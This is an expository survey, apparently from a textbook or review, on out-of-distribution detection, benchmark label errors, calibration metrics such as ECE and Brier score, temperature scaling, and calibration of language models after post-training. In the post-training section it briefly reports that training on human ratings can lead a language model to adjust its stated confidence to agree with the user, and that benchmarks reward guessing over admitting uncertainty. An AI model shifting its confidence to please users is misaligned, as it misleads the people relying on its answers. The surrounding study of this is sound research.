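$$\log p(x) = \log p_z(f(x)) + \log \left| \det \frac{\partial f}{\partial x} \right|$$

Here p_z is a simple distribution, usually normal, and the last term measures how much f stretches the space around x. Nalisnick and colleagues reported the results in bits per dimension, where a lower number means a higher likelihood. A Glow model trained on CIFAR-10 averaged 3.464 on new CIFAR-10 photographs but 2.389 on the house numbers in SVHN. A model trained on FashionMNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, averaged 2.958 on new clothing pictures and 1.833 on MNIST digits.

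The model therefore gave the unfamiliar images much higher likelihoods. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so the average difference was about 3,300 bits per image. Almost the whole distribution of SVHN likelihoods had shifted upward, so a few odd images could not explain the difference. A user who followed Bishop's rule would have rejected photographs of animals and vehicles before house numbers. Nalisnick and colleagues found the same pattern in two other kinds of generative model, PixelCNN and the variational autoencoder. But a Glow model trained on SVHN did not give CIFAR-10 a higher likelihood.

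SVHN still had the higher likelihood when they rebuilt Glow so that the stretching term was the same for every image. In the original model, that term had seemed responsible, since the other term was slightly lower for SVHN, as it should be. After analysing the simpler, rebuilt model, they attributed the gap to the means and variances of the two datasets and the curvature of the model's density.

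Variance can produce this result even in a perfect density model. Suppose each training input consists of 3,072 independent values from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, while values from a second source have the same mean but a standard deviation of 0.5. Inputs from the second source lie closer to the centre, where the density is highest, so their average log density is about 1,150 higher (in natural logarithms). Yet training inputs almost never fall there, because the region near the centre is so small.

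This suggests flagging inputs whose likelihood is either unusually high or unusually low. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (2019) tested this on small batches of images. The method fails when unfamiliar images have ordinary likelihoods. For a Glow model trained on CelebA, a dataset of face photographs, CIFAR images were closer to the expected likelihood than new face photographs were. No threshold could therefore reject the CIFAR images without also rejecting the faces.

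Li, Lu and colleagues made a more basic objection in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*. By Bayes' rule, the probability that an input is unfamiliar depends on the ratio of its density under the unfamiliar source to its density under the training source, and a model of the training data gives only the training density. In their example, familiar inputs follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and unfamiliar inputs follow one with mean 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. Flagging inputs with a low true training density gives an AUROC of about 86%, because it also flags familiar inputs far below 0. Flagging the largest inputs gives 92%, but requires knowing that unfamiliar inputs tend to be larger.

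They also found that a better density model can be a worse detector. They fitted normal distributions to a network's features for ImageNet images. When they replaced the fitted covariance with a cruder one, the model fit the familiar images less well but detected unfamiliar ones better.

These results do not rule out every generative method. *OOD Detection for EEG-based Machine Learning in High-Risk Environments* (2026) compared the MSP with SITN, a generative method, on recordings of brain activity. SITN detected recordings that the researchers had altered well, while the MSP gave altered and unaltered recordings similar scores. The classifier's accuracy fell almost to chance on the altered recordings, so a user would want to catch them.

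### Training with generated outliers

A third approach trains the classifier itself to make low-confidence predictions on unfamiliar inputs. Choosing which unfamiliar inputs to train on is difficult because they could be anything. In *Training Confidence-calibrated Classifiers for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples*, Lee and colleagues (2017) generated them with a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which a generator learns to produce images that a second network, the discriminator, cannot distinguish from real ones.

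The classifier minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{train}}\big[-\log p(y|x)\big] + \beta\, \mathbb{E}_{\text{generated}}\big[\mathrm{KL}(U \,\|\, p(y|x))\big]$$

The first term is the usual negative log likelihood on training examples. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the classifier's probabilities for a generated image and U, which gives every class the same probability. The divergence is zero when the two distributions are equal, and β sets its weight.

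The generator also trains on the second term. The discriminator pushes it toward realistic images, while the divergence pushes it toward images that the classifier assigns low confidence. Together they should produce images at the edge of the training data. *Building robust classifiers through generation of confident out of distribution examples* (2018) describes the intuition that low confidence at the edge will spread to everything beyond it. At test time, the detector again thresholds the MSP.

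Lee and colleagues reported that this joint training detected unfamiliar images better than training on some real collections of outliers. However, *Analysis of Confident-Classifiers for Out-of-distribution Detection* (2019) repeated the method on a two-dimensional problem, where the generator's output is easy to plot. Even after much tuning, the generated points covered only part of the boundary around the training data. The objective rewards a generator for finding uncertain regions near the data but does not require it to find all of them.

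Outlier exposure, a later method, uses the same kind of loss with a large collection of real images in place of generated ones. Li and colleagues tried it on a network trained on CIFAR-10. It improved detection of most kinds of new object, but not of MNIST digits, which look very different from the outliers used in training. It also lowered the network's accuracy by more than 10% on familiar classes in changed conditions, because the network had learned to make low-confidence predictions on a wide range of images.

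They also tested a separate "unfamiliar" class by training a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as the unfamiliar examples. The network correctly rejected bottles and cans, which resemble cups, but not hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines. Training on outliers therefore works best when the user can predict what the unfamiliar inputs will look like.

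### Errors in the benchmarks

Researchers usually test detectors by treating one dataset as familiar and others that share no classes with it as unfamiliar. *OpenOOD* (2022) standardised this practice and introduced the division into near and far datasets, of which only the far ones differ obviously in style. For a network trained on CIFAR-10, it counts both CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet as near. ODIN still had a low error on cropped TinyImageNet. This may be because the cropped images were small patches of larger photographs, which Liang and colleagues thought made them more distinct from whole objects.

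The second version of the benchmark, by Zhang and colleagues, added a "full-spectrum" setting that tests detection together with generalisation. This setting matters for a detector like ODIN because a score that is sensitive to any change in style can do well on far datasets and still reject familiar objects in new conditions.

Many of the test sets of unfamiliar images used with ImageNet contained familiar objects by mistake. *ICONIC-444* (2026) describes two ways this happens. A supposedly new class may overlap with a known one, as "hayfield" does with "hay", or a known object may appear by accident, such as an aeroplane in a photograph of the sky. *ClusterMine* (2025) cites an estimate that almost 60% of one popular test set, Places, overlaps with ImageNet's classes. If 60% of the "unfamiliar" images were really familiar, a perfect detector would have an AUROC of only 70%. *Level, Sharpness,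 and Corpus* (2026) found a re-encoded copy of an ImageNet validation image in a test set labelled as far out-of-distribution.

The familiar images contain errors too. According to *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (2026), a recent relabelling of ImageNet's 50,000 validation images found that 2,597 (5.2%) belong to none of its 1,000 classes. That is slightly more than the 5% of familiar images that a detector may flag under FPR95. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* also warns that even carefully cleaned test sets take their unfamiliar images from other sources, so a detector can score well by recognising the source rather than the new object. Torralba and Efros showed in 2011 that classifiers can recognise an image's source.

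Splitting one dataset by class, as Liang and colleagues did with CIFAR-100, avoids differences of source but can introduce other errors. In *Decodable but Not Detectable*, Balachandran (2026) measured an AUROC of 32.6%, well below chance, for a detector on scanned documents. The test treated memos as unfamiliar, although the network had trained on memos and the detector had been fitted with them among the familiar documents. When he removed memos from training, the AUROC rose to 91.1%. He then checked 24 standard pairs of datasets on four networks. Only the pair with CIFAR-100 as familiar and CIFAR-10 as unfamiliar showed signs of the same error, and he attributed them to the difficulty of telling the two datasets apart. The common benchmarks therefore seem free of this error.

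*Testing the Test* (2026) argues that class splits can be unsuitable even without such a leak, because classes that overlap in the chosen features give no clean boundary between normal and anomalous. That may be a reason not to rank detectors on splits such as 80 and 20 classes of CIFAR-100, but it is a weaker defence of the detectors, since a person can easily tell a red pepper from an apple.

Even with corrected test sets, there might be no single best detector. *Level, Sharpness, and Corpus* compared detectors across seventeen domains. A method based on distances between features had the lowest average failure rate, but on ImageNet, its worst case, it failed on 96% of unfamiliar images. The method with the lowest worst-case failure rate did badly on CIFAR-100 and MNIST.

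### Disagreement about the task

Li and colleagues argue that better test sets cannot solve the main problem. A classifier learns only the features that separate its own classes. Its logits show whether it is unsure which known class to choose, and its features show whether an input is unusual in the ways it has learned to measure. Neither shows whether the input came from a different distribution. They trained a network to recognise aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then tested it on dogs. The dogs' features almost coincided with the cats', and a feature-based detector had an AUROC of 53.7%, barely above chance.

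They also found the opposite error. Many ImageNet photographs contain objects from several of its classes, so a network rightly spreads its probability across several labels. Logit-based detectors barely separated these photographs from images of new classes, with an AUROC of about 60%.

A simple classifier trained on the features of both familiar and unfamiliar images, information a real detector does not have, gives an estimate of how much detectors could improve. For the largest network tested, which was pretrained on images from the internet, this classifier still fell more than 5 percentage points short of a perfect AUROC on a hard test set. No detector that uses a linear combination of those features could do better, and existing detectors scored well below it. The shortfall shrank slowly as networks got larger.

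Balachandran replied that some apparent failures come from badly built tests and disappear when the test is corrected, as happened in his own experiments. His corrected experiments nevertheless support part of the criticism. In 19 settings, a classifier trained on labelled examples of the unfamiliar inputs recognised them with an AUROC between 87% and 100%, and no detector without such examples matched it. The network contained the information needed to recognise these inputs, but the detectors failed to use it.

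Researchers also disagree about which changes a detector should flag. *ClusterMine* holds that an ideal detector reacts to new classes but ignores covariate shift in familiar ones. For many uses, Li and colleagues likewise prefer a network that handles mild covariate shift, such as images from another hospital, to one that only flags it. In *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection*, Anthony, Liang and colleagues (2026) count some inputs with covariate shift among those to reject. Their main example is ink marks on photographs of skin, which lower a classifier's accuracy and are not noted in the accompanying medical records. They define unfamiliar inputs separately for each application, because a fixed boundary would assume a perfect detector.

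They tested 40 detection methods, including ODIN, and most detected ink marks better when the colour resembled that of the skin lesions the classifier was trained on. For one widely used detector based on distances between features, AUROC was 31.5% higher for red ink than for black. These results also challenge the assumption that inputs become easier to detect as they look less like the training data. Black ink differs more from the lesions and should have been easier to detect, so the benchmarks' division into near and far would not have revealed this weakness.

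## Overconfident networks and temperature scaling

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that diagnoses it makes with 95% confidence are right about 95% of the time. A doctor who relies on that number needs it to be right, whereas a detector of unfamiliar inputs only needs to give familiar inputs higher scores than unfamiliar ones. In 2017, Guo and colleagues reported that modern neural networks were badly overconfident, and that dividing their logits by one well-chosen number removed most of the calibration error.

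### Measuring calibration

Let Ŷ be the predicted class, Y the correct class and P̂ the model's confidence. A perfectly calibrated model satisfies

$$\Pr(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ between 0 and 1}$$

Predictions rarely have exactly the same confidence, so researchers can't check this condition directly. They instead sort predictions into bins by confidence, such as 90% to 100%, and compare each bin's average confidence with the share of its predictions that were right. A reliability diagram plots each bin's accuracy against its confidence. The points of a calibrated model lie on the diagonal, and those of an overconfident model lie below it. The diagram doesn't show how many predictions each bin contains, so a point far from the diagonal may represent only a few.

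Expected calibration error (ECE) reduces the diagram to one number. It averages the gaps between accuracy and confidence, weighting each bin by its size:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\, \big|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\big|$$

Here n is the number of predictions and B_m is the set of predictions in bin m. Suppose a model makes 60 predictions at 95% confidence and gets 48 of them right, and makes 40 at 70% confidence and gets 28 right. Its accuracy is 80% in the first bin and 70% in the second, so the gaps are 15 and 0 percentage points. The ECE is 0.6 × 15% + 0.4 × 0%, or 9%. Guo and colleagues also reported the largest gap in any bin, 15% in this example, but found it very sensitive to the choice of bins.

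Clarté, Loureiro and colleagues (2023) point out in *Expectation consistency for calibration of neural networks* that a model can have an ECE of zero without using its input. For example, if ten classes are equally common, a classifier that always gives each class a probability of 10% is right 10% of the time, so it has no calibration error.

The Brier score avoids this problem. In its simplest form, it is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, which is 1 for a correct prediction and 0 for a wrong one. If an answer has a 60% chance of being right, the expected score is lowest at 60% confidence, where it is 0.24, compared with 0.36 at 95%. The Brier score also rewards a model for separating its more reliable predictions from its less reliable ones. In the example with 100 predictions, a model that gave confidences of 80% and 70% would score 0.180, while one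 that always gave the overall accuracy, 76%, would score 0.182, even though the ECE is zero in both cases.

### Well calibrated in 2005, overconfident in 2017

Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana (2005), in *Predicting Good Probabilities with Supervised Learning*, trained ten kinds of model on eight two-class problems, with 4,000 training examples per problem. The points for neural networks lay close to the diagonal, and only one of the eight problems seemed to benefit a little from correction. By contrast, boosted trees and support vector machines rarely gave probabilities near 0 or 1, even when the evidence was strong. Naive Bayes classifiers gave them too often, because they treat related pieces of evidence as independent.

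Guo and colleagues found that on CIFAR-100, LeNet, a five-layer design from 1998, had an error rate of 44.9% and an ECE of 4.9%. A 110-layer ResNet had a lower error rate, 27.8%, but a higher ECE, 16.5%. Most of the other networks they tested, on both images and text, had an ECE between 4% and 10%. The two clear exceptions were networks that classified house numbers and a set of news articles. These were right at least 97% of the time, so they had little room to be overconfident.

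The two studies are compatible. The problems in the 2005 study had two classes and at most 200 input variables. For their diagrams, Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana also trained many versions of each kind of model and chose the best calibrated one for each problem. Their result shows that small networks can be well calibrated on simple problems, which is consistent with the lower calibration error that Guo and colleagues measured for LeNet.

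### How training produces overconfidence

Guo and colleagues varied one feature of a network or its training at a time. On CIFAR-100, ECE grew substantially as they made a ResNet deeper or wider. Batch normalization worsened a six-layer network's calibration but slightly improved its accuracy. Increasing weight decay (L2 regularization) improved calibration, even well beyond the amount that gave the best accuracy. But the best ImageNet networks of 2015 used about a tenth of the weight decay that had been usual in earlier years.

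Their explanation starts from the training loss. Once a network classifies nearly all of its training examples correctly, it can still lower the negative log likelihood (NLL) by becoming more confident. Suppose its logits are 4, 2 and 0 for every example. When the first class is correct, the loss is 0.14, and doubling the logits lowers it to 0.02. When the second class is correct, doubling the logits raises the loss from 2.14 to 4.02. Doubling lowers the average loss only if the network is right on more than 94% of examples. Larger logits always lower the loss on a training set that the network classifies perfectly. But on a test set where it is right 73% of the time and the second class is correct otherwise, doubling the logits raises the average loss by 0.42. The error rate does not change, because the first class still has the highest logit.

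Guo and colleagues saw this pattern while training a 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100. Test error and test NLL both fell sharply when they lowered the learning rate after 250 epochs. Test NLL then began to rise, while test error fell further, from 29% to 27%. The network had overfitted to NLL but not to classification error. They concluded that it had gained accuracy "at the expense of well-modeled probabilities".

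They added that they could not claim causality. The training curves show that probabilities can get worse while accuracy improves, but they do not show that size, batch normalization or weak regularization is responsible in any particular network. Clarté and colleagues cite theoretical work in which even simple regression models with fewer parameters than examples are overconfident, so a network's size cannot be the only cause of overconfidence.

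### Platt scaling, histogram binning and isotonic regression

The usual corrections leave the trained model unchanged and fit a small function that converts its outputs into better probabilities. Fitting this function requires labelled examples that the model did not train on, because if the model separates its training examples perfectly, 100% confidence would seem justified on all of them.

Platt (1999) designed a correction for support vector machines, whose raw outputs are scores, not probabilities. Platt scaling passes the score z through an S-shaped curve:

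$$\hat{q} = \frac{1}{1 + \exp(-(a z + b))}$$

The analyst chooses a and b to minimise the NLL on the held-out examples. To limit overfitting, Platt replaced the target values of 1 and 0 with slightly less extreme ones. With eight positive examples, for instance, the target for each is 0.9. The method works best when the model's errors follow an S-shaped curve, as Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana found for support vector machines and boosted trees. They found it less suitable for naive Bayes. In *Beta calibration*, Kull, Filho and Flach (2017) proposed another family of curves that is equally easy to fit and works better for naive Bayes.

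Histogram binning makes no assumption about the shape of the curve. It sorts held-out examples into bins by predicted probability and replaces every prediction in a bin with the share of positive examples there. If a quarter of the examples in the bin from 30% to 40% are positive, a later prediction of 36% becomes 25%. In *Obtaining Calibrated Probability Estimates from Decision Trees and Naive Bayesian Classifiers* (2001), Zadrozny and Elkan tested the method on data from a 1998 data-mining contest and found that it significantly improved the probabilities from naive Bayes.

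Isotonic regression chooses the bins from the data. It looks for the step function that fits the outcomes with the smallest squared error and never decreases as the model's score rises. A standard algorithm finds it as follows:

1. Sort the held-out examples by score, and start with each example's outcome (0 or 1) as its own estimate.
2. Wherever an estimate is higher than the next one, replace both with their average.
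3. Treat the merged examples as one group, and repeat until the estimates never decrease.

For example, five examples with scores of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.9 might have outcomes of 0, 1, 0, 1 and 1. The second and third outcomes are in the wrong order, so the method replaces both with their average, 0.5, and the final estimates are 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1 and 1. The method is flexible, but with so little data it gives a probability of 1 to every score from 0.7 upward.

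Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana measured how much data Platt scaling and isotonic regression need, using between 32 and 8,192 held-out examples. Platt scaling gave better probabilities with fewer than about 200 to 1,000 examples, depending on the model. With 1,000 or more, isotonic regression was at least as good. Neither method improved neural networks' probabilities much, and both made them worse when there were few examples.

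These methods are for two classes. The usual way to extend them to K classes is to treat the problem as K yes-or-no questions, correct each probability separately and predict the class with the highest corrected probability. That class can differ from the network's original prediction. In Guo and colleagues' tests, histogram binning raised the error rate of a 152-layer ResNet on ImageNet from 22.3% to 48.1%.

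### How temperature scaling works

Guo and colleagues simplified Platt scaling to a single parameter, the temperature T, which divides every logit before the softmax. ODIN uses the same formula, but with much higher temperatures and only to rank images.

The table shows the effect of different temperatures on logits of 4, 2 and 0.

| Temperature | Logits after division | Probabilities |
|---|---|---|
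| 0.5 | 8, 4, 0 | 0.98, 0.02, 0.00 |
| 1 | 4, 2, 0 | 0.87, 0.12, 0.02 |
| 2 | 2, 1, 0 | 0.67, 0.24, 0.09 |
| 4 | 1, 0.5, 0 | 0.51, 0.31, 0.19 |

A temperature above 1 lowers the confidence, and a temperature below 1 raises it. The order of the logits never changes, so the predicted class and the accuracy stay the same. The procedure has four steps:

1. Train the network in the usual way.
2. Compute its logits for a set of held-out validation examples.
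3. Find the temperature that gives the lowest NLL on those examples.
4. Divide the logits of every later input by that temperature.

The third step involves only one unknown, and Guo and colleagues needed about ten iterations to solve it.

A single temperature cannot correct every pattern of errors. Suppose the example with 100 predictions is a two-class problem. A temperature of 1.96 minimizes the NLL, reducing the 95% confidences to 82% and the 70% confidences to 61%. The first group is now close to its accuracy of 80%, but the second, which was well calibrated before, is 9 points too low. The ECE falls from 9% to 4.8%. Histogram binning would correct both groups exactly if it had enough data.

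In real networks, the errors turned out to be more uniform. The table gives ECE from Guo and colleagues' tests.

| Data | Network | Uncorrected | Temperature scaling | Histogram binning | Isotonic regression | Matrix scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-110 | 16.53% | 1.26% | 2.66% | 4.99% | 25.49% |
| CIFAR-100 | LeNet | 4.85% | 2.02% | 6.48% | 2.35% | 13.24% |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-110 | 4.60% | 0.83% | 0.58% | 0.81% | 1.00% |
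| ImageNet | ResNet-152 | 5.48% | 1.86% | 4.36% | 4.77% | did not converge |
| Bird species | ResNet-50 | 9.19% | 1.85% | 4.34% | 5.22% | 21.13% |
| News articles, 20 subjects | Three-layer text network | 8.02% | 4.11% | 3.60% | 5.52% | 9.10% |

Guo and colleagues wrote that temperature scaling beat all the other methods on images. Their results include a few exceptions, such as the CIFAR-10 row, but the differences there are small. On CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, temperature scaling gave a lower ECE than histogram binning or isotonic regression for every network they tested.

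Matrix scaling replaces the division by T with a general linear function of the logits, Wz + b. Temperature scaling is a special case, so matrix scaling can always fit the validation data at least as well. But for 100 classes it has 10,100 parameters, and Guo and colleagues had only 5,000 validation images from CIFAR-100. It overfitted and left the ResNet worse calibrated than before. They also tried vector scaling, which has a separate factor for each class. The fitted factors were almost identical, which suggests that these networks were overconfident by about the same proportion in every class.

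Clarté and colleagues chose the temperature that made average confidence on the validation set equal to accuracy, instead of the one that minimized the NLL. For eight combinations of network and image dataset, the two methods gave nearly the same results. The temperatures that minimized the NLL ranged from 1.07 to 2.14. At 2.14, temperature scaling cut one network's ECE on CIFAR-100 from 19.9% to 5.3%. For the network with a temperature of 1.07, ECE fell only from 5.3% to 4.6%, because most of its calibration error did not come from general overconfidence and no temperature could have removed it.

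### Why the validation data must match the test data

Guo and colleagues assumed that the training, validation and test data come from the same distribution. The temperature is fitted to the network's overconfidence on the validation examples, so it is correct for later inputs only if the network is equally overconfident on them.

Suppose that after temperature scaling, predictions made with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time on validation photographs. The developer then switches to a new camera, and the network becomes less accurate. If its logits are about as far apart as before, it still gives 80% confidence to predictions that are now right only 60% of the time. Fitting a new temperature requires labelled photographs from the new camera.

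A change in the mix of familiar inputs can have the same effect. Suppose a network needs a temperature of 1 for photographs taken by day and 3 for photographs taken at night. A temperature fitted to mostly daytime photographs will leave it overconfident once night photographs become common. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) notes that one temperature cannot correct errors that differ between domains or classes, and that the developer has to fit it again whenever the distribution changes. Temperature scaling also cannot replace a method for detecting unfamiliar inputs, because it applies the same correction to every input.

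### What later theory added

Mattei and Loureiro (2026), in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, proved several properties of temperature scaling that users had mostly assumed. For any single input, raising the temperature makes the probabilities more spread out by nearly any reasonable measure, including entropy. Among all distributions with a given entropy, temperature scaling produces the one closest to the original prediction in Kullback–Leibler divergence.

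They also proved that temperature scaling is the only linear correction of the logits that never changes the predicted class, apart from adding the same amount to every logit, which has no effect on the softmax output. A more flexible correction must therefore either be nonlinear or change some predictions. Mattei and Loureiro cite later studies in which carefully regularised matrix scaling was competitive with temperature scaling, so its poor results in 2017 came more from overfitting than from the method itself.

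They also show that there is a single best temperature if the network makes at least one mistake on the validation examples. If it makes none, the NLL keeps falling as the temperature approaches zero, and the rescaled network gives every prediction a confidence of 100%. This can easily happen with a small validation set: a network with an error rate of 2% has a 13% chance of making no mistakes on 100 examples. A simple precaution is to forbid temperatures below 1, so that the correction cannot make the network more confident.

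The guarantee about spread applies to a single prediction. A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and usually applies the temperature to each token separately. Users raise the temperature to get more varied text, but Mattei and Loureiro constructed a small example in which this makes the whole text less varied. It happens when the higher temperature raises the probability of a first token that has only one likely continuation.

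The basic idea of temperature scaling dates back to at least 1958, when the statistician D. R. Cox used the same formula to test whether probabilities for two-class outcomes were calibrated. Mattei and Loureiro consider it an open question why temperature scaling works so well, because the best correction is generally nonlinear even in very simple cases.

### Newer image networks and biases in ECE

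*Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues, 2021) tested 180 image classifiers from 16 families and found that several of the most accurate families were also well calibrated on ImageNet before any correction. The best of them were the Vision Transformer and MLP-Mixer, which do not use convolutions, the small sliding filters on which a ResNet is based. They remained better calibrated than older networks after temperature scaling. Many readers had taken the results of Guo and colleagues' paper, whose title refers to "modern" networks, to mean that more accurate networks would be worse calibrated.

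Within most families, larger networks had a slightly higher ECE, as Guo and colleagues had found, but they also made fewer errors. Size could not fully explain the differences between families. The amount of training data had no consistent effect. For one ResNet design, ECE after temperature scaling was 1.85% with both 1.3 million and 300 million training images. Longer training made networks more accurate but worse calibrated, which fits the 2017 explanation. On blurred or otherwise damaged images, larger networks were better calibrated in most families. Minderer and colleagues suggested that architecture is a major cause of the differences between families, but they did not isolate which part matters.

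They also compared a more accurate network with a better calibrated one to see which a user should prefer when low-confidence predictions can be ignored for a fixed penalty. The first had an error rate 8 percentage points lower, and the second had an ECE 0.9 points lower. The more accurate network had the lower total penalty unless the user ignored more than 70% of predictions. Different penalties could change this result.

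Such comparisons depend on how researchers estimate ECE, and the estimate has two biases. First, averaging within a bin makes it too low. Suppose a bin contains 50 predictions at 82% confidence, of which 88% are right, and 50 at 88% confidence, of which 82% are right. Average confidence and accuracy are both 85%, so the bin adds nothing to the estimated ECE, even though confidence differs from accuracy by 6 points in each group.

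The second bias comes from chance and makes ECE too high. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model makes 1,000 predictions at confidences very close to 70%. If the predictions are split into ten bins of 100, each bin's accuracy will differ from 70% by an average of 3.7 percentage points, so the measured ECE will be about 3.7%. With 100 bins of ten, it will be about 11%. At 97% confidence, bins of 100 give an ECE of only 1.3%, because the outcomes vary less. A more accurate model can therefore look better calibrated than a less accurate one even when both are perfectly calibrated.

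Minderer and colleagues found that the number of bins can reverse a conclusion. Among ResNets that differed in size and training, the more accurate ones had a higher ECE with some numbers of bins and a lower ECE with others. This is a reason to distrust small differences in ECE, including several in the table of correction methods. It does not undermine the main result of 2017, because the fall in ECE from 16.53% to 1.26% on 10,000 test images is far too large to be an effect of the bins. Minderer and colleagues also checked their comparison of model families with the NLL and the Brier score, which need no bins, and found broadly the same ranking.

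Checking calibration can take much more data than correcting it. *The Verification Tax* (2026) estimates that fitting a temperature takes about one-twentieth as much data as estimating ECE without assuming a particular form for the errors. A developer with a few hundred labelled examples may therefore have enough to choose a temperature but not enough to confirm that it worked.

### Language models after pretraining

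Developers first pretrain a language model to predict the next token in a large collection of text, minimising the negative log-likelihood (NLL). They then post-train this base model to be an assistant, usually by fine-tuning it on good responses and by reinforcement learning, which rewards responses that people or automatic checks rate highly.

Base models are usually well calibrated in predicting the next token, so their confidence is also usually well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, where the answer is a single letter. The answer to an open question can take many forms, such as "Paris" and "It's Paris", so Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, measured confidence in the meaning of an answer. They sampled many answers to each question and used another language model to group those with the same meaning. If 14 out of 20 answers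 mean Paris, the model's confidence in Paris is 70%. Calibration in this sense means, for example, that the most common answer is right for 70% of the questions on which the model's confidence in that answer is 70%.

They tested models with between 0.5 billion and 70 billion parameters on four sets of questions. Base models that answered in a single word or a sentence were reliably well calibrated without being trained for it. Post-trained models and base models that wrote out their reasoning first were not.

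The proposed explanation resembles the one for why training on the NLL should give good probabilities. Suppose a base model is right only 60% of the time on questions where its confidence is 70%. On those questions, it could lower its loss by giving less probability to every wording of its top answer. Pretraining should find an improvement that simple, provided that the model's internal state already encodes how likely each answer is before the first word. This condition often fails when the model reasons step by step, because the answer depends on reasoning that it has not yet produced. Nakkiran and colleagues proved that a model is calibrated exactly when no improvement of this kind remains. Their evidence that pretraining finds such improvements consists only of partial proofs and the experiments.

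### How post-training affects calibration

Reinforcement learning trains a model to maximise reward instead of minimising NLL. Suppose that answer A is right on 60% of questions of some type and answer B on the other 40%, and that the model cannot tell which questions are which. It minimises NLL by giving A with a probability of 60% and B with 40%. If the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the average reward for doing this is 0.52, while the average for always answering A is 0.6. Training for reward therefore favours a model that always answers A. Its confidence, measured by repeated sampling, is 100%, but it is right only 60% of the time.

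Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, describe other causes of overconfidence. Most benchmarks give "I don't know" the same score as a wrong answer, so guessing always scores at least as well as admitting uncertainty. Training on human ratings can also lead a model to adjust its confidence to agree with the user. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) traces part of the problem to post-trained models being more confident in an answer when it appears as their own than when it comes from a user.

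It is hard to tell from developers' publications how well calibrated the leading models are. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found no calibration results in the public reports for nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. They describe their review as an illustration, so it may have missed isolated results. The earlier GPT-4 report did document how reinforcement learning from human feedback affected the model's calibration.

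The answer also depends on whether the model's confidence means the probability of the tokens, a statement such as "I am 80% sure", or a sign of doubt such as hedging or refusing to answer. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense note that a model can be well calibrated by one of these measures and badly calibrated by another. In post-trained models, stated confidence is sometimes better calibrated than token probabilities. Users usually see only the text, so correcting the token probabilities with a temperature doesn't help them unless the software displays the corrected probabilities.

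For models that reason before they answer, it also matters when confidence is measured. *CALIBER* (2026) distinguishes confidence before reasoning, which estimates how likely the model is to solve the problem, from confidence afterwards, which estimates whether this answer is right. If a model solves a problem in six out of ten attempts, its confidence before reasoning should be 60%. Its confidence after each attempt should be higher or lower depending on how the reasoning went.

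Several groups have tried to repair calibration during training instead of afterwards. *Calibration-Aware Policy Optimization for Reasoning LLMs* (2026) attributes the loss of calibration to a mismatch between calibration and the objective of GRPO, a common reinforcement learning method for reasoning models. A modified objective prevented this loss in two mathematics models, with 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters, without reducing accuracy. Both are small by current standards, so the result may not carry over to larger models.

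Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, identified an obstacle to training models to state their confidence. Reinforcement learning can reward only what a model already produces. If a model almost always claims to be at least 90% sure, it rarely produces a claim of 40% that training could reward. They therefore fine-tuned models on responses with a wide range of confidence levels before reinforcement learning. This lowered calibration error on 16 benchmarks with five reinforcement learning methods, while accuracy stayed about the same.

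As with the softmax detectors, a model's confidence can be too high overall and still rank good answers above bad ones. *Post-Training Shifts Confidence* (2026) compared three kinds of post-training on mathematics problems. Confidence was most reliable for choosing among several attempts at the same problem after reinforcement learning. Weighting the attempts by confidence at suitable points in the reasoning was 6.1 percentage points more accurate than a majority vote.

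Fixes for overconfidence are less reliable on data unlike the training data. According to *RL-ARC* (2026), earlier methods that include calibration in reinforcement learning reduce overconfidence to some extent, but the models still tend to be highly confident in wrong answers on out-of-distribution benchmarks. Calibration built into training therefore still depends on test data resembling the training data, a dependence that also limited temperature scaling in 2017.

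## Uncertainty estimates from dropout

Temperature scaling applies the same correction to every input, so it cannot lower a network's confidence only where the training data leave the answer uncertain. A Bayesian neural network can do this in principle, because it predicts with many possible settings of its weights instead of one. If settings that fit the training data equally well give different predictions for an input, the data have not determined the answer. In *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, Gal and Ghahramani (2016) argued that any network trained with dropout, which randomly switches off units, already approximates such a model. Their method, Monte Carlo (MC) dropout, needs no change to training.

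### Bayesian neural networks

David MacKay (1992) and Radford Neal (1995) did much of the early work on Bayesian neural networks. The analyst starts with a prior p(ω), a probability distribution over the network's weights ω before training. Bayes' rule combines it with the training data D to give a posterior p(ω|D), which favours weights that fit the data. The prediction for a new input x averages over the posterior:

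$$p(y|x, D) = \int p(y|x, \omega)\, p(\omega|D)\, d\omega$$

For example, suppose three settings of the weights fit the training data equally well. Near that data they might all predict a value of about 20, while far away they might predict 10, 20 and 35. The average prediction is similar in both places, but the spread is much larger far from the data.

The integral covers every combination of weights, and nobody can solve it exactly for a neural network. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which draws random samples from the posterior, approximates it closely for small networks. Foong, Burt and colleagues (2019), in *On the Expressiveness of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks*, used it as a reference, but only for networks with one or two hidden layers of 50 units, because they struggled to ensure that it converged in larger ones.

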